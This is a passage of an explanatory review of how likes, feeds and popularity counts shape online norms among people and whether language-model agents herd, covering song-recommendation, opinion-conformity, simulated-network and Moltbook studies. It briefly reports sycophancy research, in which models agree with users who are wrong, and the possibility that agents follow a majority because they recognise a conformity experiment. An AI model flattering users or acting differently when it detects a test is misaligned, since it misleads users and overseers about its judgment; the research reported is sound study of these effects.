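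This evidence is weaker than an experiment because matched authors can still differ. An author already in a bad mood, for example, might have gone on to write worse comments even without downvotes. The quality model was also crude, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the share of upvotes that comments received. It could easily miss something that readers disliked, such as a smug argument in ordinary words. The Reddit experiments assigned votes at random, but they measured the posts' scores, not what the authors wrote next.

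### Mistaking the loudest members for the group

People often treat what they see in a feed as a sign of what is common, so even a person who ignores likes can learn the wrong norm from it. *How Do Social Network Sites Influence Workout Intentions* cites an experiment that used Facebook profiles featuring alcohol to influence people's beliefs about how common drinking was.

Feeds are a poor sample of a group because a few members write most of the posts. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, in an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. In a hypothetical group of 100, the ten most active members write 97% of the posts. Nine of those ten are angry, as are nine of the other 90. Only 18% of the members are angry, but if they always write angrily and the others never do, about 88% of the posts are angry.

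Van Bavel and his co-authors Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario compare social media to a funhouse mirror. In their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, they argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline and give people a false idea of what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) warns that political parties may make the same mistake and choose policies to suit a small, very active group.

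The 97% figure shows who writes about politics, but not whether quieter users agree with them. To know whether a feed misrepresents a group's opinions, researchers have to survey the people who don't post.

Readers may also overestimate the outrage behind the posts they do see. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, messaged people within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt when writing it. Other people then read the tweet and guessed how outraged its writer had felt. In three studies, readers guessed about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale, but they did not overestimate happiness. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

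Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in these three studies. The results held after he corrected the error.

The gap could arise even if readers are good judges. Some authors may write more angrily than they feel because anger impresses their followers, a possibility Brady and colleagues also consider. Others may have played down their anger when a university research team asked about it. In either case, readers judge the group by the text because that is all they see.

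To test how people judge a whole group, the researchers showed each of 600 participants one of two made-up feeds. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage in both, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. Participants who saw that feed thought the network was more outraged. In a further experiment, such a feed also made people think that outrage was more acceptable in the network and that its members were more extreme and disliked their opponents more. The tweets in that feed presumably sounded angrier, so participants may have been drawing a natural conclusion from the text rather than making an error of their own.

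### How a false belief becomes true

A false belief about a norm can become true if enough people act on it. Suppose a forum has 100 members, of whom 10 always mock others, 40 never do, and 50 do so only if they think at least 40% of members already do. If everyone knows how many members mock others, only the first 10 do it. If the 50 wrongly believe that 40% already do, they join in, and 60 members end up mocking others.

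Then a new ranking favours mocking replies, and members come to believe, wrongly, that 45% of them mock others. The 50 who were holding back now join in, so 60% of members mock. This new norm will persist even if the forum restores the old ranking and everyone learns the true figure, because 60% is above the threshold of the 50 who joined in.

The belief doesn't always sustain itself. If the 50 would join in only at 70% or more and the feed made them believe the figure was 75%, they would start mocking. But the true figure would again be 60%, and they would stop once they learned it.

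In both cases, the 50 may all dislike mockery and go along with it because they think it is normal. But they could come to approve of it later. Brady and colleagues cite research in which people thought a group's moral attitudes were more extreme than they were, and then adopted more extreme attitudes themselves.

Separate studies support each step of this process. Feeds overrepresent the most active users, people judge a group by its feed, and participants in the 2021 experiments chose what to post based partly on what they had just seen. However, people in the experiments had no reputation to lose and no friends watching, and none of the studies followed a real group from a false belief to a lasting norm.

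### Setting norms on purpose

If people learn norms from what they see, moderators can protect a norm by making it visible. In an experiment J. Nathan Matias published in 2019, a large science forum on Reddit displayed its rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers in those discussions were more likely to follow the rules, and more newcomers took part.

Because the notices were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that they worked. But they also affected who joined in, so some of the improvement may have come from different people commenting rather than the same people behaving better. This may not matter to a moderator, since the discussion improves either way, but it matters for the theory because a discussion can improve this way without anyone's norms changing.

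Official rules can also change what people think the social norm is. *How laws affect the perception of norms* found that a lockdown law had a strong effect on this perception. According to the paper, a law could do this by changing how people behave, and so the norm itself, or by making people aware of a norm that already exists. A forum's rules could work in both ways, especially if moderators remove posts that break them.

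Moderators could also survey members anonymously and publish the results. If 80% of a forum's members say they dislike mockery, those who went along with it have less reason to continue. This should help most where the norm depends on a mistaken belief that others approve of mockery, and very little where members have come to enjoy it.

### Days, months and years

Norm drift takes time, but most of this evidence covers short periods. The experiments on likes ended after 30 choices or 25 minutes. Brady and colleagues' Twitter data went back years for some users, but their main result is about behaviour the next day. Cheng and colleagues had about a year and a half of comments, but measured quality over an author's next three comments.

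Over longer periods, the news may matter more than likes. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, tracked hostility on Twitter through 2020, a US election year, and concluded that offline events drove every major shift. Users in the most hostile and most one-sided networks magnified the effect of those events. Feedback and ranking could therefore still make reactions stronger.

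Some hostility also comes from people who would be hostile anywhere. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a 2026 survey in many countries, found that status-driven people were hostile both online and face to face. Online hostility was also worse in less equal and less democratic countries. The study is descriptive and can't show what causes these differences, but it suggests that who takes part in a discussion may matter a great deal.

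There is good evidence that likes and feeds influence what people post in the short run, but much weaker evidence that they have changed the norms of whole communities. The community-wide ranking experiment suggested earlier for polarisation could also test this. Researchers would have to follow the same members for a year, survey them anonymously about what they approve of, and then give every community the same ranking again to see whether the differences between them remained.

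## Whether language-model agents herd

People copy a crowd to save effort, to learn from others or to fit in. A language model may have none of these motives, so the evidence about people doesn't settle whether AI agents herd. The argument that they do rests on four premises:

1. Agents see popularity signals.
2. The signals move their choices further than the content of the items warrants.
3. Their choices feed the signals that later agents see.
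4. Nothing reliably corrects the result.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Suppose a company uses agents to choose software packages, and each agent sees how often others have downloaded every package. If the agents test the packages and choose by the results, the counts don't matter. If they follow the counts but people make nearly all the downloads, the agents are copying people, and their own choices barely change the counts that later agents see. If they follow the counts and also make most of the downloads, an early lead can attract more downloads, but it may still fade, as false leads did in most of van de Rijt's experiments with people.

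Agents see popularity counts only if whoever designs their input includes them. When the counts are there, agents seem to notice them. Hashemi and colleagues had models choose songs, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It mentioned the songs' popularity in its reasoning every time the counts were visible. Agents already have their own social network, Moltbook, but the best evidence on whether they follow what they see comes from controlled experiments.

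### How agents differ from people

The agents in the song experiment had no status or reward to gain from choosing popular songs, so pressure to conform can't explain their choices. A model could still defer to others without wanting approval, because it has learned from text written by people who want it. Hashemi and colleagues also cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. That research found that people often prefer the agreeable answer, so training a model on people's preferences can reinforce sycophancy.

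Most of the 13 models also showed much less position bias than people did, so an item at the top of a page should gain less from its position when the readers are agents.

The third difference makes agents more vulnerable, because agents that all run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 reviewers each misjudge 30% of products. The majority is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 products if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but on 30% of products if they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, a vote of 101 to 0 is no better evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

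The song experiment suggests that agents share leanings to an unusual degree. Agents that saw no counts, and so knew nothing of one another's choices, still concentrated their recommendations on a few favourites. Their recommendations had an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people's downloads in the Music Lab. The comparison is rough because the songs were different.

### Thirteen models and 48 songs

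Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models and ran 17 worlds for each. One world had 1,440 agents who saw no counts, and the other 16 had 720 agents each, for a total of 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 overall. Five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to Claude Haiku 4.5.

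In the weak-influence condition, agents saw the counts beside randomly ordered titles, and in the strong-influence condition, the titles were also ranked by count. Each model had eight worlds for each condition. Each agent read the lyrics of only four songs, so a low count could keep a song from being read at all.

To measure how far the counts moved each population, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, $p_i$, with its share in the same model's world without counts, $q_i$:

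$$D=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if all the shares match and grows as they move apart.

Nine times the divergence does not mean that agents copy nine times as often. Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half of the recommendations when agents see no counts. If the counts change the split to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02. If they change it to 80–20, the divergence is 0.19, more than nine times as much, although the leading song's gain is only three times as large (30 points instead of 10).

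Divergence also reflects changes that the Gini coefficient does not. If song A gets 80% of recommendations without counts and song B gets 80% with them, the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases, but the divergence is 0.83.

### Agents compared with people

The counts changed all 13 models' recommendations in both conditions. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The gap was smaller under strong influence because ranking the songs affected people more. The agents' divergence rose by about 65%, while these ratios imply that human divergence more than tripled. The larger rise among people fits the difference in position bias, although the Music Lab also changed its page layout between the two conditions.

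GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

Songs' popularity also differed between worlds. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model. That is more than the average song's whole share, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. Between two groups of 720 agents who saw no counts, the average difference was less than 0.3 points.

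The table shows two correlations for people and for each class of model, averaged over the models in it.

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song's share and its intrinsic appeal, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| The same, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Share among the first 30 and among everyone later, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The same, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

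Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the choices of the 1,440 agents in the world without counts did, for every model. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal to the same model hardly did (0.118). This suggests herding, because the larger group should have predicted better if the agents were only expressing shared taste. The high figures in the last two rows don't prove herding by themselves, since agents running one model agree even without counts and the first 30 would predict the rest to some extent anyway.

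More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result just missed statistical significance. The 13 models also differ in size, training and much else, so these correlations don't show that capability itself reduces herding.

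### Whether the songs recovered

In the Music Lab, popularity moved closer to intrinsic appeal in the second half of 15 of the 16 worlds with counts. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to the agents and found no reliable recovery. Popularity moved towards intrinsic appeal in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The worlds were about the same size as the human ones, so the agents had a similar number of turns to recover. A longer run might still have shown some recovery.

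A change near zero can mean that a population is stuck far from its independent ranking, or that it never moved far from that ranking and has little to correct. Gemma 3 4B fits the first description. GPT-5 is closer to the second, since its songs' shares under strong influence had a correlation of 0.82 with their appeal. The lack of recovery is therefore most worrying for the weaker models.

### What the comparison leaves open

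No group of people did the same task as the agents. People in the Music Lab listened to recordings and decided how many to try, whereas each agent read the lyrics of exactly four songs and recommended songs instead of downloading them. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could rule out these differences as the explanation.

The divergence measure may also exaggerate the gap. Suppose counts lift a song to a 20% share. This adds 0.46 to the divergence if the song's share without counts was 2%, but 1.06 if it was 0.1%. Even without counts, the agents' choices were more concentrated than people's, so more of their songs probably started with tiny shares. The ratios of nine and four are therefore better treated as evidence of a large difference than as precise estimates of it.

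The agents also may not have been wrong to follow the counts. An agent choosing from 48 titles knows almost nothing about the songs, and each recommendation came from an agent that had read the lyrics, so following the counts is a sensible way to decide which lyrics to read. The counts changed the agents' recommendations, but the experiment had no correct answers, so it doesn't show that the recommendations got worse.

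Each population ran on a single model, and the agents could not discuss the songs. The experiment did not include newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6. If the link with capability holds, these models should herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues expect this too, but warn that harder tasks, incentives to agree or pressure from other agents might make herding worse.

### When a majority outweighs a model's own leaning

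When agents choose between only two options, researchers can calculate when a lead will last. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested populations of agents on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", or "cats" and "dogs". Each population ran on one of nine models and usually had 50 agents. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own last answer.

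For almost all models and pairs, one formula described the chance that an agent chose the first opinion:

$$P=\tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

Here *m* is the first opinion's share minus the second's, so a 75–25 split gives *m* = 0.5. The number β measures conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if the model favours the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1. If β = 0, the agent picks at random, ignoring both the majority and its own leaning. If the others are evenly split, *m* = 0 and only the leaning affects the choice.

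When β = 2 and opinion is evenly split, an agent with a leaning of *h* = 0.2 chooses the favoured opinion 69% of the time, compared with 77% for *h* = 0.3. This small difference determines what happens when nearly everyone starts on the disfavoured side.

| Agents who hold the disfavoured opinion | Chance that the next agent chooses it, *h* = 0.2 | Chance that the next agent chooses it, *h* = 0.3 |
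|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% | 23% |

With *h* = 0.2, a population in which 95% of agents start with the disfavoured opinion settles at about 94%. If random variation lowers the share to 90% or 80%, the next agents choose that opinion at a higher rate than the current share and push it back up. The population moves away from the disfavoured opinion only if the share falls below about 72%. With *h* = 0.3, the chance that an agent chooses the disfavoured opinion is lower than the current share in every row, so that opinion keeps losing support until about 99% of the agents hold the other one.

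The comparison in the table is van de Rijt's test of whether a false lead lasts. At the boundary between staying and leaving, the chance only just reaches the current share at one point. De Marzo and colleagues derive the leaning at which this happens, for any β above 1:

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}$$

For β = 2, this gives 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, a majority opposed to the model's leaning cannot last. In a small population, a run of chance choices can eventually end such a majority even below the boundary, though this may take a very long time.

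The formula predicted that agents could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion in more than 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this on 20 pairs per model by starting populations with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. Most of the populations predicted to stay there did, and most of the others moved away from it.

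They also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a population of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones had gone. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because Gemma favoured renewables too strongly. A temporary campaign can therefore have a lasting effect, but only where the model has no strong view.

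De Marzo and colleagues call a population "misaligned" when it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even split. This need not be harmful, since a group that leans towards cats but settles on dogs would count. The agents also had no information except their own leaning and the other agents' opinions. An agent with an article to read or a calculation to check might give the majority less weight. The S-shaped curve remained when the researchers reworded the prompt in four other ways, but β and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

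### Conflicting results on model size

De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely, whereas the more capable models in the song experiment herded less. These results may conflict less than they appear to. De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions within three model families and found a pronounced difference in only one. They also turned reasoning off or minimised it wherever a model allowed, while the most capable models in the song experiment all reasoned before answering.

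The tasks also differed. A larger model may be better at identifying the majority opinion in a long list, and so follow it more closely when it has no other information. A more capable model may also be better at judging lyrics when it has them. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models both tasks with reasoning on and off.

Other research doesn't settle the matter. Hashemi and colleagues cite a test by Weng and colleagues in which 11 models saw other agents' answers to questions. All of them conformed to some extent, though the larger ones were more independent. In another study they cite, however, sycophancy towards users increased with model size.

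### When the feed gets longer

Agents on a social network see many posts at once, and the effect of a post's popularity may depend on what else is in the feed. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a network modelled on the Chinese platform Weibo, with 558 agents running one small model, Qwen-8B. Each time an agent became active, it saw 7 to 33 posts with their like and reshare counts. It could read, like or repost a post, or quote it with a comment.

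The researchers also varied how the prompt described other users' behaviour. One version left out what was typical, one described liking as the usual response, and one described reposting as the usual way to share. The table gives slopes calculated from the study's regression. A higher slope means that a post's popularity more strongly predicted that an agent would do more than read it.

| Posts shown | No stated norm | Liking described as typical | Reposting described as typical |
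|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 33 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

Popularity predicted engagement in every condition. The link was somewhat weaker in long feeds than in short ones when the prompt stated no norm, but much stronger in long feeds when the prompt described reposting as typical. A single measure of how much a model herds, such as β, may therefore not carry over between platforms, even for the same model.

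Peng and colleagues assigned the feed lengths and norms but let popularity develop on its own. A post could have been popular because its content appealed to the model, and later agents would then have responded to it with or without the counts. The slopes therefore can't show how much the agents copied one another. The differences between conditions are more informative because every condition began with the same agents and the same 50 posts, though different posts may have become popular in each.

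### One early like or dislike

An older study, *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), repeated in simulation the random-vote experiment that Muchnik and colleagues had run on a news site. Its simulator can run up to a million agents on copies of X or Reddit. The herding test used 3,600 agents running Llama 3 8B, a small model from that year, and 116,932 real Reddit comments, each starting with one like, one dislike or no votes.

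The agents' final scores were close to the human ones after an early like, but clearly lower after an early dislike. People had tended to correct an unfair dislike, while the agents added more dislikes or gave fewer likes. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents herd more readily than people and think less critically.

Ranking may explain part of the gap. The simulator orders Reddit posts with a formula that puts any post with more dislikes than likes below every post without votes. If the formula also decided which comments the agents saw, an early dislike could have hidden a comment from agents who would have liked it. The same could happen on Reddit.

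In a second test, the researchers used false posts instead of ordinary comments. An early vote made no difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000 agents, posts that began with a dislike drew more comments that disagreed with them. Since the posts were false, following the early dislike moved the agents toward the correct view.

### Evidence against easy herding

Some experiments suggest that agents are harder to sway. *Steering the Herd* (2025) tested how language-model agents combine what others believe with their own private evidence. The agents gave too little weight to evidence that agreed with their existing belief and too much to evidence that contradicted it. As a result, the public belief had to be stronger before they ignored their own evidence and joined a cascade.

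In the restaurant queue described earlier, Ema follows the two people ahead of her because their evidence outweighs hers by two to one. If she overreacted to her own contrary evidence and treated it as two separate pieces, the odds would be

$$2\times2\times\tfrac14=1$$

and she would go with her own evidence. Her choice would then tell the next person something new. This kind of overreaction delays a cascade but doesn't rule one out, because a longer run of identical choices could still outweigh it.

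*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, raises a broader challenge. Its researchers showed six recent models the instructions from these simulations and asked what the experiment was for. The models guessed correctly in 65% of cases overall, and in about 84% for studies of conformity and peer influence. An agent that recognises a conformity experiment might follow the majority because that is what people do in such experiments.

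The researchers also reran a herding study by Cho and colleagues. In the original, each agent saw how many others had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, agents discussed the question and had to infer the others' views from what they said. Herding fell sharply and in some set-ups disappeared. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original. For example, if agents changed their answers 40% of the time after discussion, they would change them about half the time when shown the counts.

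*The PIMMUR Principles* treats this as evidence that the original herding was an artefact. That criticism is fair if the agents stand in for people, who seldom get exact tallies of their friends' opinions. It is weaker if the question is how AI agents themselves behave, since an agent reading a forum or a download page does see exact numbers. The rerun may even support the claim that visible counts move agents, but it can't prove it, because the discussion also gave the agents reasons for and against each answer.

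It is harder to dismiss the possibility that agents herd because they are playing an expected part. Hashemi and colleagues used newly made songs, so the models couldn't remember which had been hits, but a model might still recognise the set-up from the well-known human experiment. However, the audit's researchers found that newer models recognised experiments more often than older ones had in a pilot. If recognition were the main cause of herding, the more capable models should have herded more in the song experiment, but they herded less.

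### What reduces herding

Letting each agent examine more items reduces herding. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, from the same list of 48, divergence under strong influence fell for all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. A longer shortlist gives songs with low counts more chance of being read. But parallel worlds still ended up with different hits. A song's share differed between worlds by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 when agents read four lyrics. The longer shortlist also tripled the number of lyrics each agent had to read.

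Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's output. Lowering it slightly increased average divergence in the eight non-reasoning models, from 1.62 to 1.75, even though less randomness might be expected to prevent lucky early leads.

Using a reasoning model looks like a promising way to reduce herding, but the song experiment compared different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off. The reasoning models were also more capable overall, which might explain why they tended to herd less. GPT-5 nano was the only reasoning model that didn't clearly herd less than the non-reasoning models under strong influence, and it scored below two of those models on the capability index.

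In a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, cited by Hashemi and colleagues, most ways of making models resist wrong answers from other agents also made them less likely to accept correct ones. On questions that a model could work out for itself, reasoning improved both its resistance to wrong answers and its acceptance of correct ones. The trade-off remained on two other sets of questions, one of which tested short factual answers. Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model lacks, so the model still has to choose whether to rely on the other agents.

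Another option is to mix agents that run different models, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues list this as future work and have not tested it. Results from De Marzo and colleagues suggest that the benefits may be limited. Across the opinion pairs, most of their nine models leaned the same way on most questions, especially models from the same developer, so mixing models from one company might add little variety.

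Even models that disagree can herd. Suppose half of a population leans towards one opinion with *h* = 0.2, the other half leans equally towards the opposite one, and every agent follows the formula above with β = 2. The leanings cancel out, but the agents still conform, so about 97% of them end up behind whichever opinion gets ahead. If the leanings are stronger, with *h* = 0.5 in each direction, each half mostly keeps its own view and the population stays evenly split. On these assumptions, a mix of models prevents herding only if their disagreements are strong enough to outweigh conformity.

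## Norms and polarisation in communities of AI agents

In the song and opinion experiments, agents made single choices and kept no memory of them. Norms take longer to form, as members of a group repeatedly post, vote and reply. Researchers can now watch AI agents do this on public sites, but votes and rankings are only two of many influences there. Controlled studies remove some of these influences, which helps to separate their effects.

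### Conventions without votes or rankings

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of agents would settle on a shared choice when nobody told them to. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, including its partners' letters. The prompt did not mention a larger group, and no agent saw how popular a letter was overall.

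With all four models tested, the whole group ended up choosing the same letter. With three of the models, this happened by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

Some letters won more often than others, even where single agents had no clear initial preference. The researchers traced this in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, too close to half to count as a preference. In their second game, they nearly always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it hadn't, so in effect each agent copied its last partner's letter. If they had only copied, Q and M would have been equally likely to win.

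But the agents were slightly less likely to give up M than Q. Agents that had matched on Q and then met a partner who chose M switched to M 94% of the time, while those that had matched on M and then met a partner who chose Q switched only 84% of the time. By the third game, agents chose M 56% of the time, and each extra M made another match on M more likely. Testing agents individually, before they had played anyone, would have missed this bias.

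The researchers also took groups that had already settled on one letter and added agents that always played the other. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% (one agent in a population of 48) and 67% of the group before the rest switched. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

The agents earned points for matching, and members of a forum may not have that incentive to agree. The result is at most a descriptive norm, since nobody asked whether the agents approved of the letter. Still, it shows that a group of agents can develop a norm without votes, a feed or ranking. A shared norm on a site for agents is therefore not enough to show that the site's votes produced it.

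### Partisan clusters in a simulated network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) looked for political division in a simulated network of 500 agents. They based each agent's persona, including its party, age, religion and interests, on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a program picked an agent, which could write about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The agent's feed had ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from accounts it didn't.

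The agents mostly followed their own side. The researchers measured this with an index that compares follows between political groups, *E*, with follows within them, *I*:

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

The index is 1 if every follow crosses group lines and −1 if none does. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Attention was also concentrated, with 10% of posts getting 90% of the reposts.

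Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But the five posts from strangers were ones other users had reposted a lot, which is a form of popularity ranking. The better test is a version that showed those five posts newest first. The table shows averages over five runs for this version and three others.

| Feed | Followers of the most followed user | Reposts of the most reposted post |
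|---|---|---|
| Strangers' posts favoured if often reposted | 203 | 243 |
| The same, with follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | 169 |
| Strangers' posts favoured if seldom reposted | 132 | 121 |
| Strangers' posts newest first | 56 | 57 |

Removing the popularity ranking made attention much less concentrated but left the partisan clusters in place. In this simulation, ranking caused much of the concentration, while the clusters came from the agents' choices of whom to follow. Hiding the popularity counts had much less effect than changing the order of posts. Showing agents more posts from the other side didn't help much either, because they still engaged mainly with posts from their own side.

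Agents with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11, and in one run it was 0.01. The correlation was higher with the newest-first feed. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is unfiltered.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to people. A language model told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than real Republicans do. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median US Facebook user got only about half of their content from like-minded sources, though that includes posts by friends and relatives, whom people seldom choose for their politics. The agents' political identities were also fixed, so the simulation could show whom they followed but not whether their opinions moved apart. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other models,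 but they call the findings a starting point and say that such simulations are hard to validate.

Researchers can validate a simulation by comparing it with an experiment on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* reports such a comparison for a simulation with 13,835 agents. Adding news to the agents' feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a study of people, and the increase was similar relative to the amount of news added. Moving news up the feed had a larger effect on the agents than adding news, but the comparison with people covered only added news. A simulation that correctly predicts how users respond to news may also be wrong about whom they follow.

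### Votes and discussion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on them, and vote them up or down. The feed can rank posts by the resulting score, and authors accumulate karma, a running total of approval. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use online services, and a person writes each agent's instructions.

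De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents from the site's first eight months. As on Reddit, most posts attracted little discussion and a few attracted a great deal. Upvotes were also very unequally distributed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, cite a study in which the top 10% of posts received about 97% of upvotes.

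This inequality doesn't show that the agents were herding, because differences in the posts' appeal or position could also produce it.

Votes on Moltbook differed from those on Reddit in one clear way. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. On Moltbook, they grew more slowly:

$$\text{average upvotes}\ \propto\ \text{comments}^{0.79}$$

By this formula, a Moltbook post with 1,000 comments gets about 38 times as many upvotes as one with ten, compared with about 100 times on Reddit. A feed ranked by upvotes would therefore give the largest discussions less of an advantage on Moltbook than on Reddit.

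De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for the difference, and none of them worked:

- **Hidden disapproval:** large discussions might attract more downvotes, but only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes were downvotes, and their share didn't rise with the size of the discussion.
- **The author's standing:** agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the discussion, but upvotes still grew more slowly than comments among authors with similar karma or numbers of followers.
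- **Timing:** votes might stop while comments continue, but posts had received more than 98% of their three-day totals of both within a day.
- **Arguments:** disputes might bring replies without approval, but upvotes grew no faster in friendly discussions than in contentious ones.

The cause is still unknown. Agents hardly ever downvoted, which also matters for norms because downvoting was the site's simplest way to express disapproval.

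### Two readings of the same site

Two studies of Moltbook's early weeks reached opposite conclusions about whether agents respond to votes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) concluded that agents interact without influencing one another.

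Feng and colleagues followed about 148,000 agents until the end of February. For each agent, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes had made the agent more active. The share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% among those with about 5 karma.

Fifty per cent is the wrong benchmark for agents that wrote only a few posts. Suppose votes have no effect, so that an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts. On average, the share of posts that come after it is

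$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 43% for one with seven, and close to 50% for one with hundreds. The 35% among low-karma agents is therefore about what chance would produce if they wrote three or four posts each. The 60% among high-karma agents is above chance, but votes may not be the reason. Agents that go on to post a lot have more opportunities to collect karma. If posts could get more votes in the busy launch period, many agents' best posts would come early, and most of their other posts would follow.

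They also compared posts with the persona in each agent's profile. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their persona after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. But the comparison didn't adjust for agents' general drift away from their personas over time. Over the first seven days of activity, the running average of similarity for posts and comments fell from 0.509 to 0.476.

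Li and colleagues tested more directly whether agents learn from votes, using data up to 8 February. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. If the agent had learned from the votes, its new posts should be closer in meaning to the successful ones and further from the unsuccessful ones. They combined the two movements into one score:

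$$\text{adaptation}=\Delta_{\text{low}}-\Delta_{\text{high}}$$

Each Δ is the change in an agent's distance from its low-scoring or high-scoring posts. If an agent moves 0.10 closer to its high-scoring posts and 0.05 further from its low-scoring ones, its adaptation score is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

The scores centred on zero. They looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes among each agent's ten posts, which removes any link between votes and content. Agents' later posts were also no more like a post they had commented on than like a random post from the same day.

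This is stronger evidence about learning from votes because it has a baseline. The test could still miss a weak effect, since three posts are a small sample of what an agent's audience likes. It also covers only agents that posted at least 20 times in less than two weeks, many of which may have been following a fixed schedule.

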